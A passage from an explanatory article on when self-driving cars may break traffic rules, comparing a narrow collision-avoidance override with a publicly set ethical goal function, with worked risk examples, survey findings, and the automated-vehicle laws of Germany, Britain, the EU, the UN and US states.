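- **Principle 0:** The car maintains its duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The car may break a traffic rule under the four conditions from the first pedestrian example: necessity in the face of an imminent collision, no lawful alternative, greater predicted harm from obeying, and no breach of duty to anyone else.
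- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, the car obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose a manoeuvre that helps traffic move, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

The third condition in Principle 1 is much simpler than a calculation of expected harm, although it sounds like one. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the planner mainly has to predict whether each trajectory ends in one and doesn't need an injury model. For example, the car may exceed the speed limit to get out of someone's way if braking would not prevent the collision.

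Under the principles, driving is a social contract in which people share the road expecting everyone to take reasonable care. D'Amato and colleagues argue that US law requires drivers to take this care, not to find the best outcome for society. They also rely on the necessity defence, which excuses some violations that prevent a greater harm. A court may reject that defence if the driver created the danger, but D'Amato and colleagues think a car should still avoid injuring people in a situation it caused.

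To apply the principles, the planner keeps track of three zones around the car, called envelopes, one inside another:

- The ride comfort envelope is the largest. Another road user inside it may force the car to brake or steer uncomfortably. Its size can reflect a manufacturer's preferred driving style.
- The duty-of-care envelope marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care. It depends on speed, grip, the type of road user and what that person can reasonably be expected to do.
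- The collision envelope lies at the car's bodywork, with a small buffer for sensor error. The planner treats a collision as imminent when it predicts that something will enter this zone.

Using the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for the middle envelope would satisfy the duty of care, but D'Amato and colleagues consider them much larger than the law requires. A car that had to keep those distances from everyone could have no permissible escape route in an emergency.

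### From normal driving to a collision

Suppose the car is on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. In normal driving, the planner looks for a trajectory that keeps everyone outside the comfort and duty-of-care envelopes and obeys the traffic code. If it can't find one, it drops the comfort requirement and keeps the other two.

A pedestrian then steps into the lane, inside the duty-of-care envelope but far enough away that the planner predicts no collision. The planner first tries to restore the full distance at once. If that is impossible, it may briefly stay closer to the pedestrian than the envelope allows, but it must keep the full distance from everyone else. It must also stay on its own side of the line, because a breach of the envelope does not by itself justify breaking a traffic rule.

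If the pedestrian moves closer and the planner predicts a collision, it works through four options in order:

1. Avoid the collision lawfully, with everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope.
2. Avoid it lawfully, with only the pedestrian inside that envelope.
3. Avoid it by breaking a traffic rule, without bringing anyone else into the envelope and with a lawful or safe end to the manoeuvre.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to make the collision less severe, still without bringing anyone else into the envelope, and finish in a safe state or a minimal risk condition.

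The car therefore swerves at the third step if the oncoming lane is empty, and otherwise brakes in its lane at the fourth.

In the last situation, a fault such as a camera failure leaves the planner unable to perceive its surroundings. The planner then begins a fallback manoeuvre but still follows, as far as it can, the requirements that applied just before the failure. If it had predicted a collision with the pedestrian, it assumes the pedestrian is still there.

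Expressed as a rulebook, the priorities are duty of care to uninvolved people, avoiding the collision, the traffic code and comfort, in that order. The result resembles an experiment by Censi and colleagues, in which the planner stayed in its lane when they ranked at-fault collisions above other collisions.

### A pedestrian who may not be there

The narrow override and minimising expected harm can lead to opposite actions when the car is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors detect a pedestrian just ahead who is real with probability p. If the car brakes in its lane, it will hit the pedestrian, if real, with severity 0.3. If it swerves across the double yellow line, it will miss the pedestrian, but a bend hides the oncoming lane, and there is a 0.02 chance of hitting an unseen vehicle with severity 0.8.

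Expected harm of staying = 0.3 × p

Expected harm of swerving = 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016

The two are equal when p = 0.016 / 0.3, or about 0.053. Above that probability, swerving has the lower expected harm:

| Probability that the pedestrian is real | Staying | Swerving | Lower expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.016 | Stay |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.016 | Stay |
| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.016 | Swerve |
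| 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.016 | Swerve |

The narrow override may forbid the swerve in every row, because its fourth condition protects other road users and the planner can't detect whether any are in the oncoming lane. D'Amato and colleagues discuss this kind of case under the necessity defence. If a car moves into an area hidden from its sensors, nobody can reasonably determine the harm it might cause, so a court might find the manoeuvre negligent rather than necessary.

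They do not specify how likely an unseen vehicle has to be before it blocks the manoeuvre. If an engineer required a clear view of the lane, the car would stay behind the line even if the pedestrian was almost certainly real. At a 0.95 probability that the pedestrian is real, staying behind the line carries nearly 18 times the expected harm of swerving.

One reason to accept this drawback is that the 0.02 is much harder to check than a view of an empty road. It might come from average traffic counts that don't fit this bend at this hour. How much this matters depends on p. If p is 0.10, swerving becomes the worse choice once the chance of meeting a vehicle exceeds 0.0375, so an estimate that is half the true value could lead to the wrong decision. If p is 0.95, the chance would have to exceed about 0.36. The case for swerving is therefore less sensitive to errors in the estimate when the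 detection is clear than when it is faint.

Engineers could allow for this by replacing the clear-view requirement with a limit on the risk to unseen road users, much like the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk. The override would then cover more emergencies, but someone would have to choose the limit and justify it to the people in the other lane.

### A goal set by the public

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission took up the question of when automated cars might break traffic rules. Its members included Jean-François Bonnefon of the Moral Machine survey. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the group describes traffic rules as a means to road safety, "not an end in themselves". Its Recommendation 4 asks policymakers and researchers to use data from manufacturers to find situations where a rule gets in the way of safety, and to choose among three remedies:

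- Change the rule, so that the car can act safely and lawfully.
- Have the car hand over control, so that a human decides whether to break the rule.
- Let the car break the rule if it can explain why, and leave the courts to judge whether safety justified it.

Comfort and efficiency do not count as justifications. The group is also cautious about the third remedy and asks researchers to study whether it is reasonable to expect software to weigh a legal rule against other values.

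The second remedy, handing control to a human, is unlikely to help in an emergency. The group insists that the human must have enough time and information, and it cites a simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve. With two seconds to react, none of the participants kept the car on the road. Handing over is more realistic when the car has already stopped, for example behind a double-parked truck, and a remote operator has time to look.

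Reed and colleagues try to turn the recommendation into a method. They propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what society wants from an automated system. The planner would use it to score possible actions and choose the best one, even if it breaks a traffic rule. For decisions about speed, the function might include the risk of a collision, the road and weather, the car's condition, and the behaviour of other road users.

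They argue that people have to write this function because software can't reliably learn it from examples. Crashes are rare, so no set of recordings covers every kind of crash. Even with enough recordings, a network would learn what drivers did without learning the values behind it, and it couldn't justify its choices afterwards. They therefore propose a hybrid car, in which neural networks handle tasks such as recognising objects while explicit rules and the goal function supervise them.

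Under "augmented utilitarianism", the function could account for the final outcome as well as who acts, what kind of action they take, and how the event appears to others as it unfolds. Society could therefore treat braking in lane differently from swerving at someone, even if the expected injuries were equal.

Legislators would adopt the function after public consultation and tests in simulation. Reed and colleagues suggest that an international body such as the United Nations' road-safety forum could create the common framework, while a minister in each country would be responsible for the values. A car crossing a border would switch to the local version. Manufacturers could still sell sporty or comfortable driving styles within the function's limits, but owners could not alter the function. This rules out the "ethical knob", a proposed control that would let passengers choose how much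 to favour themselves over other people.

### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Reed and colleagues chose two violations to show why fixed rules would not be enough. Respondents who favoured some flexibility on speeding gave three main examples. A car might exceed the limit to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic, slow down gradually after entering a lower limit, or keep pace with surrounding vehicles so that frustrated drivers don't overtake dangerously. None of these respondents wanted cars to travel much faster than the limit or to speed because a passenger asked.

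A car can avoid many cases of the first example by not starting a marginal overtake, and it can avoid the second by slowing down before the sign. Keeping pace with traffic is a stronger example, but it would tie the car's speed to other people's violations and remove the direct control over speed that strict compliance offers.

Most respondents thought that avoiding a collision could justify mounting the pavement as a last resort. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. A minority opposed it in all circumstances because of the danger to people on the pavement, including children and people with impaired sight or hearing. Many also warned that hitting a kerb at speed could burst a tyre or make the car lose control.

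Some respondents suggested comparing the risk of staying on the road with the risk of mounting the kerb, and mounting it only if the car is moving slowly and detects nobody on the pavement. A goal function could make that comparison and also penalise driving close enough to frighten someone, which a simple test for collisions would miss. The narrow override gives a clear answer in only some of these cases. It permits the car to mount the kerb to avoid an imminent collision if the pavement is clear. An ambulance stuck behind the car does not meet that condition, so the car has to stay on the road unless the local law has a suitable exception.

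Reed and colleagues considered limiting the goal function to exceptional situations, which would bring it closer to the narrow override. They saw a serious problem, because engineers would have to define in advance situations that are by nature unexpected. D'Amato and colleagues avoid listing situations by using predicted distances to define an emergency. This definition is easier to program, but it leaves out emergencies that do not involve a collision with the car itself.

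The main weakness of the goal function is that Reed and colleagues describe its purpose but give no formula or weights, so nobody can yet test whether it would choose better than the override in a given situation. Someone would still have to decide how much extra risk to people on the pavement is acceptable to clear a path for an ambulance. In Flinders University's *How robots can rule roads*, co-author Leon Kester says the goals should be open to revision if cars stop serving society's aims. People would first have to notice a bad weighting, possibly after it has hurt somebody.

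A goal function could also give the public less control than it appears to. Voters can understand a law against driving on the pavement, but they can't easily tell how a car will behave from a table of weights. Simulations would help, provided they included the situations that later cause problems on the road.

In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) made a first attempt to collect the values for such a function. They asked people in the UK to rate 30 statements about a self-driving bus, then used 28 of the ratings to score eight values such as safety, legality and cost. For instance, agreeing that the bus should risk its passengers to avoid a pedestrian raised the score for other people's safety and lowered that for passengers' safety. Trust, legality and safety ranked as the most important, and cost as the least. A planner couldn't use these scores directly,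 because they don't show how much of one value people would give up for another.

### When the car misreads the scene

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, errors in perceiving and classifying objects remain the main way deployed self-driving cars fail. These errors affect all three proposals. A strictly compliant car that detects a pedestrian who isn't there brakes needlessly, and the driver behind may hit it. A car with a narrow override may cross a solid line needlessly, but only if it also classifies the other lane as clear, so it has to make two errors at once to hit anyone there. A single fault, such as a dirty sensor, could cause both errors.

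A planner that minimises expected harm takes uncertainty into account, but it can still make errors. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 detections like the one in the pedestrian example, and the software correctly gives each a 0.10 chance of being real. If the cars always stay in lane, they hit 100 pedestrians, for a total harm of 30. If they always swerve, they hit about 20 oncoming vehicles, for a total harm of 16. Swerving causes less harm overall, but about 18 of those 20 crashes happen when there was no pedestrian in the road.

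The people in the oncoming vehicles would find that reasoning hard to accept, and it also depends on accurate probabilities. If only 40 of the 1,000 pedestrians were real, staying in lane would cause a total harm of 12, and the policy of swerving would cause more. Engineers can check such probabilities against records of common objects, but they have far less data on rare ones.

The narrow override only partly avoids this problem. D'Amato and colleagues treat a predicted entry into the collision envelope as an imminent collision but set no minimum confidence for that prediction, so a developer still has to decide how much confidence justifies crossing the line.

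### Opportunists and bystanders

People may learn to take advantage of a car whose responses they can predict. A pedestrian who knows that the car will always brake can step out without waiting, and a driver who knows that it will always restore its following distance can cut in. Both tactics work against strict compliance and also against the narrow override, since the car drops back each time somebody enters its duty-of-care envelope. A goal function could include a penalty for delay, but a car that braked late to discourage opportunists would be putting them in danger to deter them.

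None of the three proposals includes data on how often people would do this. It matters more whether opportunists can transfer danger to someone else. If the planner minimises expected harm, a person who jumps into the road can make the car swerve towards an innocent driver. Under the narrow override, the same person can make the car brake or cross into an empty lane, but can't make it knowingly endanger a third party. This is a practical justification for Principle 0 that doesn't depend on any theory of rights.

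D'Amato and colleagues point out that the principle also stops a crash from involving more people. Its drawback is greatest when a small risk to a bystander would prevent a severe injury. If a swerve would almost certainly save a pedestrian but bring the car slightly too close to a cyclist, the planner must reject the swerve, even if it predicts no contact with the cyclist.

The European expert group takes a middle position on risks to bystanders, although it applies to general driving policy instead of individual emergencies. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road, manufacturers may program cars to give them more space, even if other road users then have less. But the change must not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level. The experts suggest that the same principles for distributing risk could also guide a car's behaviour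 in an unavoidable crash. A fleet's crash statistics can show whether a manufacturer has kept within the limit on harm to other groups, but a planner can't check this during a single swerve.

### Is an imminent collision too late?

The narrow override could come into effect too late for the car to use it. This is partly because the override requires a collision to be "imminent", but also because the car can't break a rule while braking could still avoid the collision, even if a planner that looks ten seconds ahead has predicted it. The car must therefore rely on steering in the interval when braking can no longer prevent the collision but swerving can.

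Simple physics shows how short that interval is. Suppose, with invented but plausible values, that the car brakes at 8 m/s² and needs to move 2 metres sideways, accelerating sideways at 5 m/s². The sideways movement takes √(2 × 2 / 5), or about 0.89 seconds, at any speed. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs these distances:

| Speed | To stop | To swerve clear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.3 m | 8.9 m |
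| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 14.1 m | 13.4 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25.0 m | 17.9 m |

At 10 m/s, the override can't prevent the collision, because a pedestrian who is too close for the car to stop is also too close for it to swerve clear. At 20 m/s, the override helps when the pedestrian appears between about 18 and 25 metres ahead. On most city streets, then, permission to cross the line in an emergency would save few pedestrians who step out suddenly, though a smaller sideways movement would sometimes be enough.

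The goal function appears to have an advantage here because it could let the car act before a collision is imminent, for example by moving a metre over the line when it passes a crowded pavement. The narrow override forbids this if the rule about the line is explicit, though Principle 2B may allow it if the wording is flexible. D'Amato and colleagues cite *Leming v. Texas*, in which a court held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane to some degree when that is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

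But the car can also slow down early, without breaking any rule. If it approached the crowded pavement at 15 m/s instead of 20, it could stop in 14.1 metres. That would avoid the collision in every case where a swerve would have been the only escape at 20 m/s. A lower speed also works if the oncoming lane is occupied or hidden. This is a strong argument for strict compliance, as long as the law the car must obey includes the code's general duty to drive at a safe speed. Driving more slowly everywhere would hold up traffic, so engineers still have to decide where the extra caution is worth the delay.

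### Does compliance reduce crashes?

Research on human drivers suggests that obeying traffic law reduces harm. Reed and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Elvik and others that treats speed as a critical factor in the risk and severity of crashes. In 1995 Parker and colleagues found that drivers' violations were more strongly linked to crashes than their errors were. That link may not carry over to software, because human drivers who break rules are often impatient or careless in other ways too, while a planner can be programmed to cross a lane line under set conditions without driving less safely otherwise.

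Self-driving cars have a good overall record, but it doesn't show how much difference obeying the law makes. Waymo's published data suggest much lower rates of injury and property damage than human benchmarks, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. In 2021, Waymo also simulated 72 fatal crashes with its software in place of the human driver whose manoeuvre had led to each one, and none of the fatal collisions occurred. However, Waymo ran these simulations itself, and self-driving cars differ from human drivers in attention, reaction time and field of view as well as in how closely they follow the law.

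In a study by Noah Goodall, which Reed and colleagues cite, automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggests that where the automated vehicles stopped at intersections, and for how long, probably contributed. The drivers behind may have expected a rolling stop or an earlier start. This supports the argument in MTLR's post that a lawful car can be dangerous when it ignores local habits.

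The figure covers only one type of crash, so it doesn't measure the total danger. A car that stops fully at every sign might be hit from behind more often but hit fewer pedestrians. The figure also doesn't show that breaking the rules would help. The cars may have stopped in places where the law didn't require it, and engineers could make them brake more smoothly without making them run stop signs. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would compare the same software on the same roads with strict and flexible versions of one rule, and count every type of crash.

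### What the public expects

Most people in Britain want self-driving cars to follow the rules more strictly than human drivers do. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,860 people at the end of 2021. Asked about driving today, 77% agreed that drivers sometimes need common sense as much as a rule book, and 42% agreed that the rules sometimes have to be broken (29% disagreed). But 80% expected self-driving vehicles to always stick to the rules, and 91% wanted companies to be able to explain what their vehicles did.

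The preference for obeying traffic rules extends to places with few formal rules. Golchoubian and Azad (2025), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, asked 116 people about an automated golf cart moving among pedestrians. Participants expected the cart to follow common traffic rules.

Support for strict compliance weakens when the question mentions a collision. In their 2023 survey, Reed and colleagues asked about two situations involving a bus and double white lines, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement):

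| Statement | Average | Complete agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing the lines to pass a cyclist at 14 mph | 7.68 | 40.9% |
| The bus should break the rules to avoid a collision, for example by crossing the lines to avoid a pedestrian | 7.32 | 31.0% |

These answers fit the narrow override closely. The cyclist in the first statement is riding faster than the 10 mph limit in the British exception, so overtaking would be unlawful, and a delay does not justify it. The 80% in the earlier survey who said self-driving vehicles should always obey may have had ordinary driving in mind.

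The same researchers held two workshops, where the 15 participants gave a stricter answer. They thought a self-driving vehicle should obey the rules by default, even if breaking one would help an emergency vehicle get through. The workshops were small, and most of the 1,502 survey respondents in the analysis came through Facebook, so neither result reliably measures national opinion. The difference between the two results may also reflect what participants believed the technology could do.

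People are less certain about who should bear the risk. The survey asked whether the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision, even at the expense of other road users. The average answer was 5.23, and the most common was the midpoint of the scale. Respondents were more supportive of emergency action to avoid a pedestrian at the risk of injuring passengers, with an average of 6.96.

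Experiments with explicit probabilities also count against pure minimisation of expected harm. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues ran two studies with 1,638 participants in total (*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, 2019). In the first, a car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either choice might hit someone. When participants knew the probabilities, their preferences changed considerably with the numbers, but less so when the probabilities were unknown. The results suggest people regard staying in lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise the expected loss.

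In the second study, participants judged the car after it had hit someone. The bad outcome affected their opinion of staying in lane less than their opinion of swerving. A manufacturer might therefore face less public anger for a crash in lane than for an equally harmful swerve, which would be a commercial reason to choose the default even where swerving would have injured fewer people.

Much of this research concerns emergencies. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to routine decisions such as overtaking a cyclist. People may also find it hard to judge such decisions from a written question. When Tennant and colleagues showed drivers a picture of a cyclist on a residential street, 71% agreed that self-driving vehicles would cause frustration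 if they took longer than humans to deal with the situation. Reed and colleagues propose showing people simulated manoeuvres, including both the broken rule and the delay or collision avoided by breaking it, and asking which ones they would accept.

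## What do the laws on automated vehicles say about breaking traffic rules?

Laws on automated vehicles generally require the car to obey the traffic code, and many also require it to avoid collisions. Few specify which duty takes priority when the car can't meet both. California's rules include a safety exception, and Germany lets a human supervisor approve a manoeuvre that breaks traffic law. Elsewhere, engineers mostly have to derive an override rule from general duties.

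Most of these laws set out what a manufacturer must show before a car goes on sale or into service, not what the car may do on a particular street. The law firm Sidley's guide *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities in the European Union test and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Once the car is on the road, the ordinary traffic code applies as well.

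| Law and status | Must the system obey all traffic rules? | Is there a safety exception? | May it rank people? | Who may authorise a departure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (in force) | Yes | Not spelled out for emergencies | Not by personal characteristics | A technical supervisor |
| Great Britain (Act passed, safety principles in draft) | The risk of a violation must be acceptably low | Not spelled out | No disproportionate extra risk for any group | Nobody named; emergency services may give instructions |
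| European Union (in force) | Yes, those of the country it drives in | A duty to brake or steer in an emergency | Not by personal characteristics | Mostly a matter for national law |
| United Nations (voted on, not yet in force) | Yes | A duty not to cause collisions | No provision reported | Police and similar officials, in draft guidance |
| US states (in force) | Yes | Explicit in California | No provision in the states below | No power like the German supervisor's |

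### Germany

Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. With its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the Bundesregierung aimed to move these vehicles from testing into regular service, at first within fixed operating areas. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, governs their approval and operation. Parliament last amended it in May 2026.

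Section 1e of the Act, as passed in 2021, lists what the car's equipment must be able to do. The equipment must follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers, without human help. It must also include an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid all harm, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are in danger whichever way the car goes, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

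An engineer could write the first part of this as a rulebook that ranks danger to life above damage to property, so the car would hit a parked van to spare a pedestrian. The order is less clear for minor injuries, because the section gives top priority to life and doesn't mention them. The ban on using personal characteristics doesn't define the term or settle whether the car may consider how many people are at risk. Being on foot is probably a fact about the situation rather than a personal characteristic, so the Munich planner could keep its separate injury formulas for pedestrians and people in vehicles, but wearing a helmet is harder to classify.

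Section 1e is unusually specific about a car that can continue only by breaking traffic law, such as one stuck behind a double-parked truck:

1. The car puts itself into a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor, who must be a human being, decides whether to release a manoeuvre. Section 1f allows this only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
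4. The car checks any manoeuvre that the supervisor sets. If it would endanger anyone, the car must refuse and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

A departure therefore needs two approvals, one from a person and one from the software. Halder and colleagues recommended a similar check before their planner breaks a rule on purpose. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly, so one person can look after several cars, but passengers may have to wait while that person deals with another car. The section also doesn't declare the approved manoeuvre lawful, which matters for liability.

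This procedure can't help when a pedestrian steps into the road, because nobody can review a proposal in under a second. Only the accident-avoidance system is fast enough in that case. Section 1e includes both a duty to obey traffic rules and a duty to avoid accidents, but it doesn't specify which takes priority. A human driver who swerved over a solid line to save someone could rely on German law's general necessity defence for minor offences. Whether that defence also covers a choice that engineers made months earlier is a question of liability.

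### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test", which requires it to be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". Section 1 defines "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the Act does not require perfect compliance. It gives no figure for "acceptably low", and its limit on risk does not distinguish a sensor error from a deliberate swerve.

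The Secretary of State must judge safety with particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The government published its draft in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft has ten principles, and these bear most directly on override rules:

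- **Principle 1:** The vehicle should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits and road markings.
- **Principle 3:** It should anticipate hazards and act in time to avoid or minimise harm.
- **Principle 6:** It should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
- **Principle 8:** It should respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials.

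The draft doesn't rank its ten principles. If a pedestrian steps out beside an empty oncoming lane, Principle 1 keeps the car on its side of the double white line, while Principles 3 and 6 favour crossing it. A developer could reasonably argue that a minister who has "regard" to all ten should accept a brief, safe crossing. Another could argue that the car should only brake. Both designs might be authorised, and two cars on the same street would then behave differently.

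The required standard of driving does not fill this gap, because it supports either design. The Act requires the principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers, and the draft sets the standard at exactly that level. British law already judges careless driving by human drivers against this kind of benchmark. A careful driver would probably cross the line for the pedestrian, but people who answered an earlier call for evidence included obeying all road traffic laws among the marks of careful and competent driving.

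Some respondents considered the standard too low for a machine. In a previous consultation, 56% had supported it and 39% opposed it. The government kept the standard because nobody could define or measure a higher one and because it matches the United Nations text. The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce meaningful statistics.

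Authorities will instead look at how the car behaves. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering using a driver good enough to enter examiner training as its benchmark. An examiner could watch how a car deals with a blocked lane. Emergencies are much harder to observe, so evidence about emergency swerves would have to come mainly from simulation or a test track.

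The draft's approach to people differs from Germany's. Principle 7 calls for particular consideration around pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people, so it takes age into account. This need not conflict with a ban on weighing personal characteristics, because giving a child more room in ordinary traffic is different from choosing which of two people to hit. The draft doesn't directly address how to make that choice between two people. Principle 6 would count against a planner that lowered total harm by shifting much more of it onto cyclists.

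Principle 10 affects planners that learn from recordings, because any human driving data a developer relies on should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. Most of the drivers in the German motorway recordings would not meet this standard. The government left explainability out of the principles to deal with it elsewhere, although the European expert group had made an explanation a condition for letting a car break a rule.

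### What happened to the Law Commissions' questions?

The Act resulted from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. In their 2018 consultation, the commissions asked whether a car might speed, mount the pavement, or edge forward through pedestrians who would otherwise block it indefinitely, even at some risk of touching them.

By 2022 the Commissions were focusing on the overall standard of safety. *Automated vehicles* lists the three options they considered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require ministers to publish a standard, which became the Statement of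 Safety Principles.

The choice between these standards affects the override rule. Under the fault-based standard, a developer would have good reason to keep the car in its lane, because a crash after a swerve is more likely to count as the car's fault. A standard based on the average driver concerns total crashes, so the developer would be freer to choose whichever response causes fewer.

The draft principles don't address the specific questions about speeding, pavements and edging forward. Principle 1 applies to speed limits and includes no tolerance for merging or overtaking, so a developer has no express permission to exceed them. Most respondents in 2018 accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, but the draft has no exception for this either. An engineer who wanted to include one would have to rely on the principles about harm.

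### The European Union

Regulation 2022/1426 contains the EU's approval requirements for fully automated vehicles. Annex II requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates and to give the highest priority to protecting human life. In a critical situation, the car must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions.

Like the German Act, the annex also forbids a planner to weigh people by personal characteristics when a danger to life is unavoidable. It adds that the system may not prioritise the lives of people inside the car over the lives of those outside, and that the avoidance strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account. At least where lives are in danger, the first addition rules out the "selfish" planner from the Munich experiments, which minimised only its own car's risk. The second supports a separate injury model for pedestrians and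 cyclists. None of these provisions specifies when protecting someone justifies crossing a solid line.

Some duties include exceptions. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) examines a 2021 draft that required the car to leave enough space to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. The draft allowed the gap to be too short temporarily if other road users caused this, for example by cutting in, but the car then had to readjust. Maierhofer and colleagues had built a similar exception, limited to three seconds, into their safe-distance formula.

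In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed the EU's rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. For valet parking, it lifts the small-series scheme's limit of 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type a year. It also adds tests of whether the car follows traffic rules, including giving way when leaving a space and at junctions. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path.

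Even in a car park, the law leaves it to the manufacturer to specify the safe distance the car must keep and the "smallest relevant object" on which that distance is based. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the software needs half a second to react and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only about 2 metres from 10 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore choose a short distance if it also chooses a low speed. The approval authority decides what counts as passing the test.

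### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Governments voted on the same requirements under two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and voted unanimously for the rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, approved the rules under a 1998 agreement.

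As of December 2026, the rules had been approved but were not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft text, provisionally numbered 185, under the 1958 agreement. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties, or at least 13 of the 62, object within the six months ending on 30 January 2027. The regulation would enter into force on the day of its adoption. Thirteen objections seem unlikely after June's unanimous vote.

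Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each country decides whether and how to implement the version under the 1998 agreement. A country that applies the version under the 1958 agreement must recognise approvals granted by other countries that apply it.

Both versions require the automated driving system (ADS) to comply with traffic laws and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech. Sidley quotes the draft template as stating that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft also states that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity".

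A duty not to *cause* a collision is narrower than a duty to minimise harm. Suppose a pedestrian steps out while another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. If the car swerves into that vehicle, it clearly causes the crash. If it brakes in its lane and still hits the pedestrian, a lawyer could argue that the pedestrian caused the collision. On this reading, the wording supports the priorities of D'Amato and colleagues, who don't let the car endanger one person to save another. The wording is less helpful when the oncoming lane is empty, because neither choice causes a second collision and the only obstacle to swerving is the traffic rule.

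An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, covers that case a little better. Its text, which Lexploria reproduces, requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". That condition covers other collisions but not traffic offences, so the regulation still doesn't state whether the car may cross a road marking to avoid a crash.

The new regulation sets few numerical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could include its override rule in that argument, state when the car may cross a line, and support those conditions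 with simulations. An authority could accept quite different conditions from different manufacturers.

Traffic codes also vary between countries. UN rules for driver-assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, state that full compliance with national traffic rules might not be achievable because those rules are so complex and varied. They rely on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this. A driverless car has no driver to do that, so its developer needs a version of the rules for each country, or has to keep the car out of places whose rules it can't follow.

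Police officers and other officials can direct a car to do something the signs forbid. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* proposes guidance on the regulation under which manufacturers plan for instructions such as pulling over, giving way, moving out of the way or avoiding a particular road. The instruction might come through lights, a siren, a written sign or a spoken message. A manufacturer may use a remote operator to respond, or let the officer drive the car. This doesn't give the manufacturer's staff a general power to waive traffic law.

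### The United States and China

State law governs driving in the United States, and many states make compliance with it a requirement for driverless operation. Section 545.454 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driverless vehicle to be capable of operating in compliance with the state's traffic laws. Arizona has a similar requirement and also requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. These requirements don't by themselves forbid an override, because a car that deliberately crosses a line to avoid a crash is still capable of obeying the law. The ordinary traffic code, including any exceptions, still applies to the manoeuvre.

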